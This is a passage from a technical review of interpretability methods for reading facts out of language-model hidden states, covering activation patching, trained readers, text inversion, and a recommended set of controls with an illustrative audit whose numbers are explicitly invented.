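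Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where a run carries factual information, while editing shows where a change can alter the output. An edit in one layer may override what several other layers contribute. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) go further and conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. They searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found a case in which edits at random locations worked as well as training the whole model.

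The same caution applies to extraction, since a successful patch at layer 8 doesn't make layer 8 the best place to edit the fact. Hase and colleagues also found that tracing peaks varied a lot between facts, with many in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 of GPT-J. Comparing average curves could therefore show a match or mismatch that doesn't hold for any particular currency.

### Recall in newer architectures

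Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most GPT and LLaMA models, causal tracing again pointed to early MLPs at the subject's last token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention modules also had large effects. DeepSeek models built on LLaMA behaved like the LLaMA models.

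The methods gave conflicting results on how much Qwen depends on attention. When Choe and colleagues restored a state but kept the most important attention layer at its noised value, the effect in Qwen 2.5 1.5B fell by only 8 per cent. Doing the same to the most important MLP layer cut it by 84 per cent. When they set attention updates to zero over five early layers, however, the model produced far fewer words related to the subject. They prefer this second result because, they argue, information can bypass a single blocked attention layer.

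The experiments don't establish the conclusion that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention layers, because early attention also brings the parts of a name together at its last token. If it is blocked, the model might be left with "States" instead of "United States", and the related words would disappear no matter where the facts were stored. Meng and colleagues saw stronger early attention in GPT-J than in GPT-2 XL, and suggested that a model with fewer layers has to gather the name in one or two of them. There are exceptions within model families too. Blocking early attention also did the most damage in LLaMA 3.2 3B, and one of the DeepSeek models built on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

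For extraction, storage in attention and name assembly by attention would both make source layers below those attention layers unreliable for long names.

Mamba models replace attention with a state that they update token by token. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) adapted attention knockout to these models in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* and tested 672 facts that all their models could complete. Cutting the link from the subject to the last token in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the answer, as it does in GPT-2. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) had found a similar flow of information with a coarser method that blocked a token's influence on all later tokens.

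The relation behaved differently, with GPT-2 depending on the relation words mainly in its earliest layers and the Mamba models depending on them in later ones. If this carries over to patching, a patch in the middle layers of a Mamba model might destroy less of the relation when the slot comes last. Endy and colleagues also couldn't explain why, in Mamba-1, blocking the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to almost 1. Knockouts can evidently do more than remove information, so a change in probability needs careful interpretation.

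Some recent models have a separate memory that takes over part of the early layers' work. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (January 2026) describes a design called Engram, which looks up vectors for short sequences of tokens and adds them to the hidden state. In that paper, a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram lookups at layers 2 and 15 formed its representations of names earlier than a comparable model without them. Its layer 5 was most similar to about layer 12 of the comparable model. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram lookups at the same two layers.

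This design would break an assumption behind early extraction, that copying the embedding of "France" into "The official currency of x" reproduces the run on "The official currency of France". The lookup depends only on the tokens in the text, while the hidden state controls how much of the result the model uses. After the patch, the model would still look up sequences such as "of x" instead of "of France". A failure from an early layer might then mean only that the patch didn't change the lookup, so the researcher would have to replace the lookup tokens as well.

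### When the subject arrives too late

Vision-language models provide a natural case in which a subject may reach the language model above its enrichment layers. Many of them convert an image into vectors and feed these into a language model that was first trained on text, called the backbone. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, asked 14 such models factual questions about things in pictures. They kept only cases in which the model could identify the thing shown, then asked the backbone the same question with the name in text. (For models trained on images from the start, they compared image and text questions to the same model.)

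Eleven of the 14 vision-language models did worse with images than their backbones did with text. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 28 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 44 per cent for its backbone. Gemma 3 showed no gap, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did slightly better with images. With text, the backbones used early MLPs at the subject's tokens, as GPT-2 XL does. The three LLaVA-type models that Venhoff and colleagues examined didn't use these early MLPs when they answered from an image, but Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did.

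Venhoff and colleagues think that the LLaVA-type models recognise the subject too late for the early MLPs to recall facts about it. They trained probes to identify what was in a picture from the language model's hidden states. In the LLaVA-type models, accuracy was poor in early layers and rose sharply in the middle to late ones. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, it was high throughout. But the probes used hidden states averaged over the question's tokens, so they show when the subject's identity reaches those tokens. The model might have recognised the subject earlier at the image positions.

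Another experiment used 100 questions for each LLaVA-type model that the model had got wrong and its backbone had got right. Copying the backbone's early MLP outputs for the subject's name into the image run led the models to answer 35 per cent of these questions correctly on average. Copying the same outputs to random positions still fixed 16 per cent. The difference supports the idea that the image run lacks something the early MLPs normally supply. But the copied outputs came from a run that had the name in text, so they could have brought in facts directly, and the result doesn't prove that late recognition caused the failures.

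Back-patching should help if a subject that becomes identifiable late only needs another pass through the early layers, yet it fixed just 13 per cent. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it looks, because of the layers Venhoff and colleagues chose. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, they copied states from layers 27 to 37 into layers 13 to 23, which are already above the earliest MLPs. In the two smaller models, they took states from layers 6 to 16, possibly before the subject was identifiable. A better test would first use the probes to find where the subject becomes identifiable, then copy that state into the first few layers.

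When the models reasoned in writing, they could write the subject's name and then process it as text, which gave the subject another route through the early layers. LLaVA-1.5-13B improved by 9 percentage points, while its backbone improved by 1. Pixtral-12B rose from 36 to 48 per cent, overtaking its backbone's 45. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by a point, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less structured answers.

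## When the template or the reading model supplies the answer

A right answer doesn't show that an early state for "France" already held the currency if the layers above the patch can still add information to that state. Other explanations are possible too, and each undermines a different claim. The template can make the answer likely by itself, so in some runs the state may not have mattered at all. The reading model can look up the answer once the state identifies the country. One of the many target layers can also produce the right word by luck.

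### Other sources of a right answer

A template about currencies tends to produce the names of currencies, whatever vector is patched into the slot. Li and colleagues give sample outputs from Llama 3.1 8B for a text about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, each from a single pair of layers. After "The official currency of x", the patched model produced text about the United Arab Emirates and the dirham. After "The monetary unit of x", it produced text about the peso, followed by a statement that the official currency is the US dollar. Neither output points to New Zealand, but the second would be marked correct if the stored answer were just "dollar".

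A hit of this kind undermines even the claim that the currency can be extracted, because the model might have written the same word after an unpatched "x". This holds whether or not the source model and the reading model are the same.

More subtly, the reading model may supply the answer itself. If its later layers look up "dollar" from the country's identity, the currency is still extractable, but the correct answer isn't evidence that the source run had already retrieved it. If the reading model is a different model, the correct answer doesn't even show that the source model has learned the currency.

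When the same model produces the representation and reads it, the known-facts filter has already shown that the model can state the fact, so the patch adds no evidence of that.

Luck matters because the lenient rule gives each state so many attempts. If a single output contains the right answer by accident with probability p, the chance of at least one hit in n independent attempts is

P(hit) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

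With p at 1 per cent and Llama's 32 target layers, the chance is about 28 per cent. The real chance is lower because the attempts aren't fully independent, but a single success could still be luck, so it is poor evidence about that particular fact. This problem, too, is the same whether the test uses one model or two.

### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues first checked whether a model can answer questions about the usual test facts without a hidden state. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B the source text followed by the question, both in plain words, and compared the answers with those from patching. They also tested a trained reader, a reading model fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states. Their reader used the training method from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt) and received the states of all the tokens in the text instead of just one.

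Across six relations, text alone and the trained reader both averaged 0.64 on Llama, while patching averaged 0.38. On Ministral, text alone averaged 0.68, the trained reader 0.61 and patching 0.27. Patching did worst even though it had an attempt at every target layer and the others had only one each.

Li and colleagues argue that if the readers were using information in the states that the text doesn't provide, they should have outperformed the plain text prompt. This comparison fairly tests whether the states add anything to the text, but not whether facts can be extracted from them. The prompt contains the subject's whole name and the words around it, while a patch supplies one vector. The bigger problem is with the facts tested, since both models can work out the currency of the United States from its name, and a right answer therefore can't show which run the knowledge came from.

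The table shows the Llama scores for each relation. The last two columns come from a repeat of the patching run and an experiment with reconstructed text.

| Relation | Text alone | Patch | Patch, repeated | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Food's country | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
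| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The repeat used updated code that processed the runs one after another instead of in parallel on separate GPUs. The average rose by 11 points, and patching overtook text alone on athletes' sports. Li and colleagues attribute the change to non-determinism. But all six scores went up, which looks more like a systematic difference between the two versions than random variation. Either way, a gap of a few points between patching and another method is weak evidence of a real difference here.

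The template's wording could also easily mislead the trained reader. When the question about the New Zealand coin included an uncertain suggestion that the currency was the forint, the reader still answered that it was the New Zealand dollar, but when another version asserted a wrong currency, it answered that the currency was "indeed the Shekel". One harmless rewording of the question about foods lowered the score by as much as 60 per cent.

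Reading one model's states with another mostly failed. Li and colleagues trained a Ministral reader on Llama's states, and it scored zero on currencies, while a Llama reader scored 0.79. The Ministral reader's wrong answers were fluent. For example, given the states for a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, it gave Japan as the dish's origin. To patch between the two models, they fitted an affine map from one model's states to the other's, and scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.14. They say better training might help.

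### Rebuilding the text from one state

A reading model could also recover the source text from the hidden states, which researchers call text inversion, and then answer the question from that text. To test whether inversion was possible, Li and colleagues trained models on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its hidden states at layer 15.

The reconstructions were almost word for word when they were made from the states of all the tokens. Those made from only the last token's state kept the sentence's general structure but lost many of the names. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The researchers then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama model, which never saw the states.

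The last column of the table shows that text reconstructed from one state did at least as well as the main patching run on currencies, foods and products, but much worse on positions, sports and constellations. The comparison favours patching because it could succeed at any of 32 target layers. When Li and colleagues patched only from layer 15 into the first layer, reconstructed text did better than patching on five of the six relations.

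So a single state often preserves enough of the text for a model to answer from its own knowledge. Inversion could therefore explain the successes, but this doesn't show that a patched model works this way. On the other three relations, patching produced answers that the reconstructed text couldn't support. That may only reflect imperfect reconstruction, since the reconstructions tended to lose details like the name of an athlete or a star.

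### Facts about invented people

Li and colleagues separated the two models' knowledge by teaching the source model facts that the reading model couldn't know. They invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama on about 36,000 short biographies and interviews, and kept the original as the reading model. The source text was "My name is" followed by the person's name, and the templates were phrases such as "The favorite food of x".

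The PersonaQA dataset has three versions. In the original version, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the Shuffled version, the same facts are assigned to the names at random, and Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the Fantasy version, the names and answers are made up. For instance, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

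On the Fantasy version, patching and the trained reader both scored zero for all six attributes. The source model had learned the facts, because when asked in plain text, it gave the right answer for between 50 per cent (board games) and 92 per cent (music genres) of the people. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Ministral, patching scored very slightly above zero, but only because the answer matched part of a longer word.

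On the Shuffled version, patching seemed to have some success, scoring 24 per cent for sports and 27 per cent for board games. Li and colleagues checked this by scoring the same outputs against the wrong list of answers. They also ran a test without patching, asking an ordinary Llama each question 32 times with different random seeds and counting a success if any answer was right.

| Facts the source model learned | Answers that counted | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Game |
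|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | Original | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Original | Shuffled | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| No patch, 32 answers | Shuffled | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Fantasy | Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

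The scores depend on which answers counted as correct and hardly at all on what the source model had learned. A source model that had never seen the shuffled facts scored 0.22 on them for sports and 0.27 for games, almost the same as the model that had learned them. The apparent successes on the Shuffled version are therefore no better than chance.

The unpatched test also reproduced most of these scores, with the same pattern of zeros and higher values. Its scores were slightly lower than the patched ones, which Li and colleagues attribute to the chat model's wordy answers running past the 20-token limit. There are so few popular sports and board games that 32 attempts often include the right answer.

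The trained reader had only one attempt, so it was less likely to be right by luck. When it read the model that had learned the shuffled facts, it named the correct new country for 3 per cent of the people and the country from the original version for 94 per cent. The source model had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, but the reader still answered as the name would suggest.

Li and colleagues take this as a sign that reading models rely on their own world knowledge. That is likely, but the source model may also have contributed. It began as an ordinary Llama, and fine-tuning may not have removed its old association between the name Aziz and Pakistan. The patched state could have carried that association along with the name. The result does show that the newly learned fact did not reach the reading model's answer.

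### When an association overrides the text

A similar conflict arises when a text gives an object an unusual property. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) used source texts such as "Here is a purple broccoli". They copied the states of the object's name into the template "The color of x is green or purple?" and counted how often the model chose the colour from the text. They asked each question with the options in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second option.

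For objects with a strong usual colour, four models chose the colour in the text between 23 and 48 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a random choice between the two options. The rate was about 12 to 28 points higher for objects without a strong usual colour. When the template gave a few examples and left the answer open, the models produced the unusual colour only 5 to 18 per cent of the time.

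Gong and colleagues trace these preferences to how often words occur together in training text. In Llama 3.2 1B, a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between an object's two most frequent colours raised the odds of a preference about ninefold. But word counts alone didn't predict the preferences well, scoring 0.62 at telling biased and unbiased objects apart, where 0.5 is chance.

A low rate could also mean that attention carried little of the word "purple" into the state for "broccoli". When Gong and colleagues corrected for the model's usual preference by subtracting its scores for the same question about plain "broccoli", the rate rose to between 49 and 73 per cent. This suggests that many of the states did carry the colour, but the rate could also rise if states identified the broccoli only faintly. Such states would favour green less strongly than the plain word does, so the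 subtraction could leave purple with the higher score.

This kind of interference is much harder to notice with real facts. The usual answer to a question about America's currency is also the right one, so a model that used nothing from the state except "America" would still answer correctly.

### A reading model that knows more than the source

Li and colleagues also built a larger Fantasy dataset, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, and taught the reading model facts about 160 of the people. For the other 40, they patched in states from a source model that had learned facts about all 200. Patching scored between 0.18 and 0.47, with an average of 0.35 across the six attributes.

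Li and colleagues then replaced the source model with an ordinary Llama that had learned none of these facts. Patching scored between 0.24 and 0.50, averaging 0.37. They reason that the score should have been zero if patching faithfully read the source model, and they conclude that the answers came from the reading model's own knowledge.

Guessing could explain most of these scores. Suppose all ten answers are equally common, and the 32 outputs for one person mention d different answers between them. The chance that the right one is among them is then

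P(hit) = d / 10

A model would score between 0.24 and 0.50 by mentioning an average of 2.4 to 5 of the ten possible sports. A reading model that had learned those ten sports could easily do that without recognising anyone, so zero was the wrong benchmark for a test with so few possible answers.

If the reading model had been using its own knowledge of the people, it should also have scored higher. It knew the favourite sport of 97 per cent of the people it had learned about when asked in plain text, but it scored only 0.35 for sports when given patched states from the ignorant source. If those runs used people it knew, as Li and colleagues' description implies, the patched states rarely led it to the right person.

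The trained reader averaged 0.24 with the knowledgeable source and 0.27 with the ignorant one. It had one attempt per question, so random guessing among ten equally common answers would have given 0.10. Either some answers were more common than others, or the reader recognised some of the names. A linear probe trained on the knowledgeable source's states averaged 0.25. Li and colleagues think the probe's answers are more likely to come from the states, although a probe would also score higher if some answers were more common than others.

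The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that the reading model drew on its own knowledge of each person. It gives better evidence that the test couldn't detect what the source model knew, because the scores were no higher when that model had learned the facts.

Li and colleagues also patched representations of the people from the Shuffled version into a prompt that asks for a description. When the source and reading models had both learned the facts, the output contained the right answer in 19 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. According to their table, the figure was 2 to 3 per cent when only the source model had learned them, the same as when neither had. But their text describes this mixed run as one in which only the reading model had learned the facts. If the text is correct, the result would mean that the reading model's knowledge wasn't enough by itself.

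### What the method promised

Ghandeharioun and colleagues said from the start that the layers after the patch could add information. By their standard, then, the method succeeds even if the model produces "dollar" by looking it up after the patch, and Li and colleagues' results don't contradict that. But the original paper also presents the framework as a way to answer questions about a model's computation, and it concludes that the source state "carries enough information about many attributes that a targeted Patchscope can extract". A reader could easily take this to mean that the state contains the attributes themselves.

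The experiments on invented people count against that stronger interpretation and against using one model to find out which facts another has learned. They are less of a problem for the narrower use of the test, in which a model's states are patched back into the same model to see whether a single vector can trigger a lookup.

A failed reading doesn't show that the source model lacks the knowledge, or even that the state lacks it. In the Fantasy test, the fine-tuned source model could name most of the invented sports in plain text. But the reading model had never seen the word "zephyrball" and would have had to spell it out from a single vector. The state could also have held the fact in a form that only the source model's own later layers could use. Or the source model might not have retrieved the fact, since continuing "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't require knowing the person's favourite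 sport.

Untrained patching can also miss information that other methods recover from the same kind of state. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took the last token's state from short texts and asked about each text's main point and one detail. On Llama 3.1 8B, patching scored 0.027 out of 1, a LatentQA reader scored 0.475, and their own method scored 0.608. Their method reconstructs the text from the state, then has a separate model answer from the reconstruction alone, so researchers can see whether an error arose in reconstructing the text or in answering the question.

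Some of this gap may reflect better guessing. The trained methods were trained on more than 165,000 texts of the same six kinds, and each method used its own best layer. But a gap this large is hard to explain unless the states held much information that patching missed. Zhao and colleagues note that a failed reconstruction by their own method may likewise reflect the limits of the model doing it rather than missing information.

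### Trained readers and new facts

If the Fantasy test failed because the reading model couldn't interpret unfamiliar states, a better-trained reader might do better. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used about a million examples to train readers to answer questions about a model's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict the words before or after the states the readers received. They trained each open-model reader only on states from the ordinary version of a model, then used it to read states from a copy they had fine-tuned on facts about invented people.

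The original PersonaQA data wasn't public, so the experiment used a newly built Shuffled version with 100 people. Across three open models, the untrained readers named the right attribute about 5 per cent of the time and the trained ones about 14 per cent. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from Anthropic, the trained reader reached 35 per cent. That reader's training differed from the others' in several ways, so the higher score may not come from the model itself.

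Luck is a less likely explanation for these scores than for the patching results. Shuffling removes the clue in the name, and each trained reader gave one answer instead of 32. Many of the answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving one of them would score about as well as the untrained readers. The improvement from 5 to 14 per cent therefore probably came from facts in the source model's states. This goes against Li and colleagues' suggestion that a reader may need to have learned the same facts as its source.

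It isn't clear how high the score could have gone. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55 per cent of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get 50 per cent right. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the states may not represent the facts very robustly. On the yes-or-no questions, their readers for Llama and Qwen did better than the fine-tuned models themselves. The researchers didn't use the Fantasy version, because they wanted answers made of words that the readers had already learned.

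A clearer test uses models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues tried their reading model on 20 such copies of Gemma 2 9B, made by other researchers. It identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the models' internal states.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a newer kind of reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the design in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It trains two models together, one to describe a hidden state in words and the other to rebuild the state from the description. In the secret-word experiment, each of four base models had three fine-tuned copies, which concealed "moon", "ship" and "snow".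 The readers had been trained only on the base models, yet named the hidden word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions.

The three copies of a base model processed the same prompt, and the same reader described their states, but it produced a different word for each copy. Neither the text nor what the reader learned in training can explain that difference, so it must have come from the states. But a secret word is an easier target than an invented person's favourite sport. Each copy was fine-tuned to hint at its word, so it is likely to represent that word in almost any conversation, whereas the sport is relevant only when someone asks about it.

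Trained readers can still answer from knowledge they gained in their original training. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that this knowledge dominated the answers when readers were applied to topics that Chinese models censor. In another test, a model was given a logic puzzle that lacked a key piece of information, and the reader couldn't identify what the model was confused about.

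The training questions may encourage such guessing. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) think that many LatentQA questions ask for details that are hard to retrieve from the states, which may reward a reader for inventing a plausible answer. They wrote new questions by splitting a model's written reasoning in two, giving the reader states from the first part and asking about the second. They chose questions that the text of the first part wouldn't answer but its states plausibly could. Switching to these questions, with no other change, raised the reader's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Their readers still made things up frequently, even after further improvements.

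## Controls to run and how to report a result

Six controls cover most of the ways a right answer can mislead. The table lists them in a sensible order to run, from those that take almost no effort to one that requires training a second model.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the placeholder unpatched | The template makes the answer likely by itself | "dollar" appears after a plain "x" |
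| Patch in another country's state | Any country's state leads to the answer | Japan's state produces "dollar" |
| Put the same state into another relation's template | The state promotes one word whatever the question | "dollar" appears after "The largest city in x" |
| Patch in a random vector of equal length | Any disturbance at the slot leads to the answer | Random vectors score about as well as real states |
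| Name the country in plain text | The model doesn't know the fact | The model can't name the currency in plain text either |
| Change the fact in the source model only | The reading model supplies the answer | The old answer appears instead of the new one |

### Controls that need only one model

If the model always picks its most probable next token, "The official currency of x" has only one unpatched continuation, so a single run serves as the control for every country. When the patched test counts the best of 28 outputs, a fair comparison needs 28 chances too. The researcher should sample 28 unpatched continuations and score them by the same rule, as Li and colleagues did with 32 in their test on invented people.

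Biran and colleagues made a similar check when they filtered their two-hop questions for shortcuts, which removed 10 to 14 per cent of 82,020 questions, depending on the model. A low score on the unpatched template is only mildly reassuring, though, because the model may treat "x" as an algebraic variable and never name a currency, whereas a vector for any country might prompt it to name a common one.

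The control with another country's state tests whether the answer depends on the state. The main experiment has already patched Japan's state into the currency template, so the researcher only has to score Japan's saved outputs against "dollar". The answer should be "yen" for Japan's state and "dollar" for the United States' state. Scoring every state against every currency gives a grid in which the hits should lie on the diagonal.

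*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a grid of this kind for fine-tuned models that each had one correct word for a reader to find. Off-diagonal hits were rare except for "book" and "song". For one base model, "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the descriptions where it was wrong, which helps explain why the models whose word was "book" had seemed so easy to read. In the currency test, "dollar" and "euro" are the words most likely to appear where they are wrong.

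The other country should resemble the first in everything except its currency. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a similar control in an experiment that swapped internal states between questions a model had answered with high or low confidence. Inserting a state from any other question can disrupt a run, so the experiment compared swaps between confidence levels with swaps within a level, using the same 400 receiving questions. It also matched the questions by length. For currencies, a researcher could pair countries from the same region whose names have the same number of tokens.

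Patching the representation of the United States into "The largest city in x" tests for a different problem. If the model outputs "dollar" here too, the representation is probably promoting that word directly, perhaps because the source sentence mentioned a price or was about to. If the model outputs "New York City", the representation works with more than one relation, though this doesn't show whether it held both facts or only the country's identity.

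A random vector needs the same length as the real state because every later layer adds something to it. Those additions would soon swamp a very short vector and hardly change a very long one. If h is the real state and g is a list of random numbers, the control vector is

r = ‖h‖ · g / ‖g‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Karvonen and colleagues rescaled vectors for a related reason when they trained their readers. They gave each inserted vector the length of the placeholder's own state, then added it to that state instead of overwriting it.

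Random vectors are an easy control to pass. They don't resemble anything the model normally computes, so the output may be gibberish that names no currency. A harder control patches in the average of all the countries' states, rescaled in the same way. The average should keep much of what countries have in common and lose most of what distinguishes them.

The known-facts filter already includes the plain-text prompt. If the researcher keeps the facts the filter removes as a separate group, the other controls can help show whether any successes in that group were luck.

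### A fact that only the source model has learned

When GPT-J both produces and reads the state, none of these controls can establish which run supplied the information in the answer, because both runs use the same weights, which encode facts about the dollar.

To separate the two runs, the researcher needs a fact on which two models disagree. Suppose someone fine-tunes a copy of GPT-J until it states that the currency of the United States is the florin, and keeps the original model as well. There are then four ways to combine them:

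| Source model | Reading model | Answer if the state supplies the currency | Answer if the reading model looks it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | dollar | dollar |
| Changed | Original | florin | dollar |
| Original | Changed | dollar | florin |
| Changed | Changed | florin | florin |

The two explanations predict different words only for the mixed pairs. When the same model supplies the representation and completes the prompt, both explanations predict the same word, even after fine-tuning. This is why the test needs two different models, and why it is the strongest of the six.

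The changed model should state the new fact in plain text, preferably in several wordings, and the source sentence must not mention that fact. The new answer should be a word the reading model can already write. If the reading model is the original version of the changed model, the vectors are more likely to mean the same thing in both. The researcher should also count how often "florin" appears when neither model has learned the new fact, and score every output for both the old and the new answer.

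A successful result may have another explanation. If the model was fine-tuned to say that America uses the yen, its hidden state for America might have moved closer to its state for Japan, and an unchanged reader could then produce "yen" because the vector resembles Japan's. Patching the same vector into "The capital of x" would help to check this. If the model writes "Washington", the state still identifies America, and it probably carries the new currency too. If the model writes "Tokyo", the fine-tuning has blurred the two countries.

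The source model's states may still contain the new fact when the test fails. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a trained reader can express a concept from whether the states it receives contain that concept. But if the old answer keeps appearing, the researcher shouldn't use the test to find out which facts the source model's states contain.

The control takes a lot of compute, but not a prohibitive amount. Li and colleagues estimate about 96 GPU-hours to fine-tune one source model on their invented people, and about 102 for one patching evaluation. They also suggest looking for existing disagreements between models, such as facts that only one model could have learned because its training data ended later. Croatia, for example, replaced the kuna with the euro in 2023. However, it is hard to find two such models whose hidden states are similar enough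 to exchange.

### What many attempts do to a score

If each of K target layers has a chance p of producing the right answer by luck, independent attempts all miss with probability (1 − p)^K, so

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With GPT-J's 28 target layers, a 2 per cent chance of a hit at each layer becomes a 43 per cent chance of at least one hit, and 5 per cent becomes 76 per cent. Searching all pairs of layers makes the problem far worse. With the 1,600 pairs in the two-hop experiment on Vicuna 13B, a one-in-a-thousand chance per pair would produce at least one hit 80 per cent of the time.

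Because real outputs overlap, the true figure usually lies between p and the formula's result. The easiest way to measure it is to use another country's state with the same scoring rule.

It is better still to remove the extra attempts. The researcher can choose one source layer and one target layer using a separate set of facts, then report the score for that pair on the facts kept for testing. Zhao and colleagues chose the layer for each method on 2,172 texts and reported results on 1,560 others. For patching, the best layer was 21 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4 in Mistral Small 24B, which suggests that researchers shouldn't carry a choice over from one model to another. (Patching scored below 0.03 on both models, so these two choices may be mostly noise.)

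A single pair of layers will miss some facts that are extractable elsewhere. If that matters, the researcher can count how many of the 28 outputs agree on an answer instead of accepting any one of them. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating how much to trust a trained reader's answer when it is looking for a secret word. When the reader wrote its answer freely, agreement among twenty sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence. When the researchers could list the possible answers in advance, scoring each one directly worked better and also raised accuracy. Asking the reader to state its confidence as a number was useless. Nobody has shown that agreement between target layers works as well for untrained patching, but it is at least harder to get by luck than a single correct answer.

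### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher tests 100 countries whose currencies the model can name in plain text, with one source sentence for each. She uses 40 other countries to choose source layer 8 and target layer 5. She then patches from source layer 8 for each of the 100 countries and counts hits in two ways, first if the currency appears at any of the 28 target layers, then only if it appears at layer 5. As a control, she replaces each country's state with that of another country picked at random, but still looks for the original country's currency.

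| Scoring rule | Right country's state | Another country's state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 28 target layers | 51 | 18 | 33 |
| Target layer 5 only | 34 | 6 | 28 |

Without the control, the test appears to work for half the countries. But 18 of the currencies also appear when the state belongs to the wrong country, so only the difference of 33 depends on having the right one. That difference slightly understates the effect, because some of the countries that would have succeeded by luck would also have succeeded without it. If lucky hits are equally likely for every country, the share of real successes e follows from the score s and the control score c:

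e = (s − c) / (1 − c)

This gives 0.33 / 0.82, or about 40 per cent, for the lenient rule and 0.28 / 0.94, or about 30 per cent, for the fixed pair.

Fixing the target layer reduces the number of hits by 17 with the right state and by 12 with the wrong one. Most of the apparent benefit of trying 28 layers therefore also occurs with a vector unrelated to the country. The other five hits might come from countries whose currency emerges only at other target layers, but a difference that small could also be chance.

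The two control scores also show how far the outputs overlap across target layers. If each of 28 layers gave an independent 6 per cent chance of a lucky hit, the chance of at least one would be 82 per cent. The researcher saw 18 per cent, about what three independent attempts would produce. Assuming independence would have greatly exaggerated the problem here, but trying all the layers still tripled the rate of false hits.

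To check that 34 against 6 isn't itself a fluke, she can use McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues also used to compare methods. It ignores countries where both states succeed or both fail. Suppose four countries succeed with either state. That leaves b = 30 that succeed only with their own and c = 2 that succeed only with the other:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 28² / 32 = 24.5

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If she had used five sentences per country, she would have needed to combine their results into one per country before running the test.

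### Shared answers

The euro affects both columns of the audit. Suppose 20 of the 100 countries use it. With partners picked at random, about four of those 20 will get another euro country (20 × 19/99 ≈ 3.8). If France's partner is Germany and the model writes "euro", the state has worked correctly, but it counts as a false hit in the control. At a success rate of about a third, this would account for roughly one of the six hits at the fixed pair. The researcher can avoid this by choosing partners whose currencies have different names, since a search for "dollar" would match both Canada's currency and Australia's.

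Shared answers can also inflate the main score. Suppose that 16 of the 34 hits come from the 20 euro countries, a success rate of 80 per cent, and 18 come from the other 80 countries, a rate of about 23 per cent. The model could have scored the 16 hits by recognising a European country and writing "euro", without knowing which country it was. Random partners would rarely reveal this, since most of them come from other continents. Sweden and Poland are better partners because they are in Europe but have their own currencies. If patching in their representations also produces "euro", the vector may carry little more than the country's region.

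It helps to give the score for each currency separately, or to average within each currency before averaging across them, so that the euro counts once instead of 20 times.

### What to report

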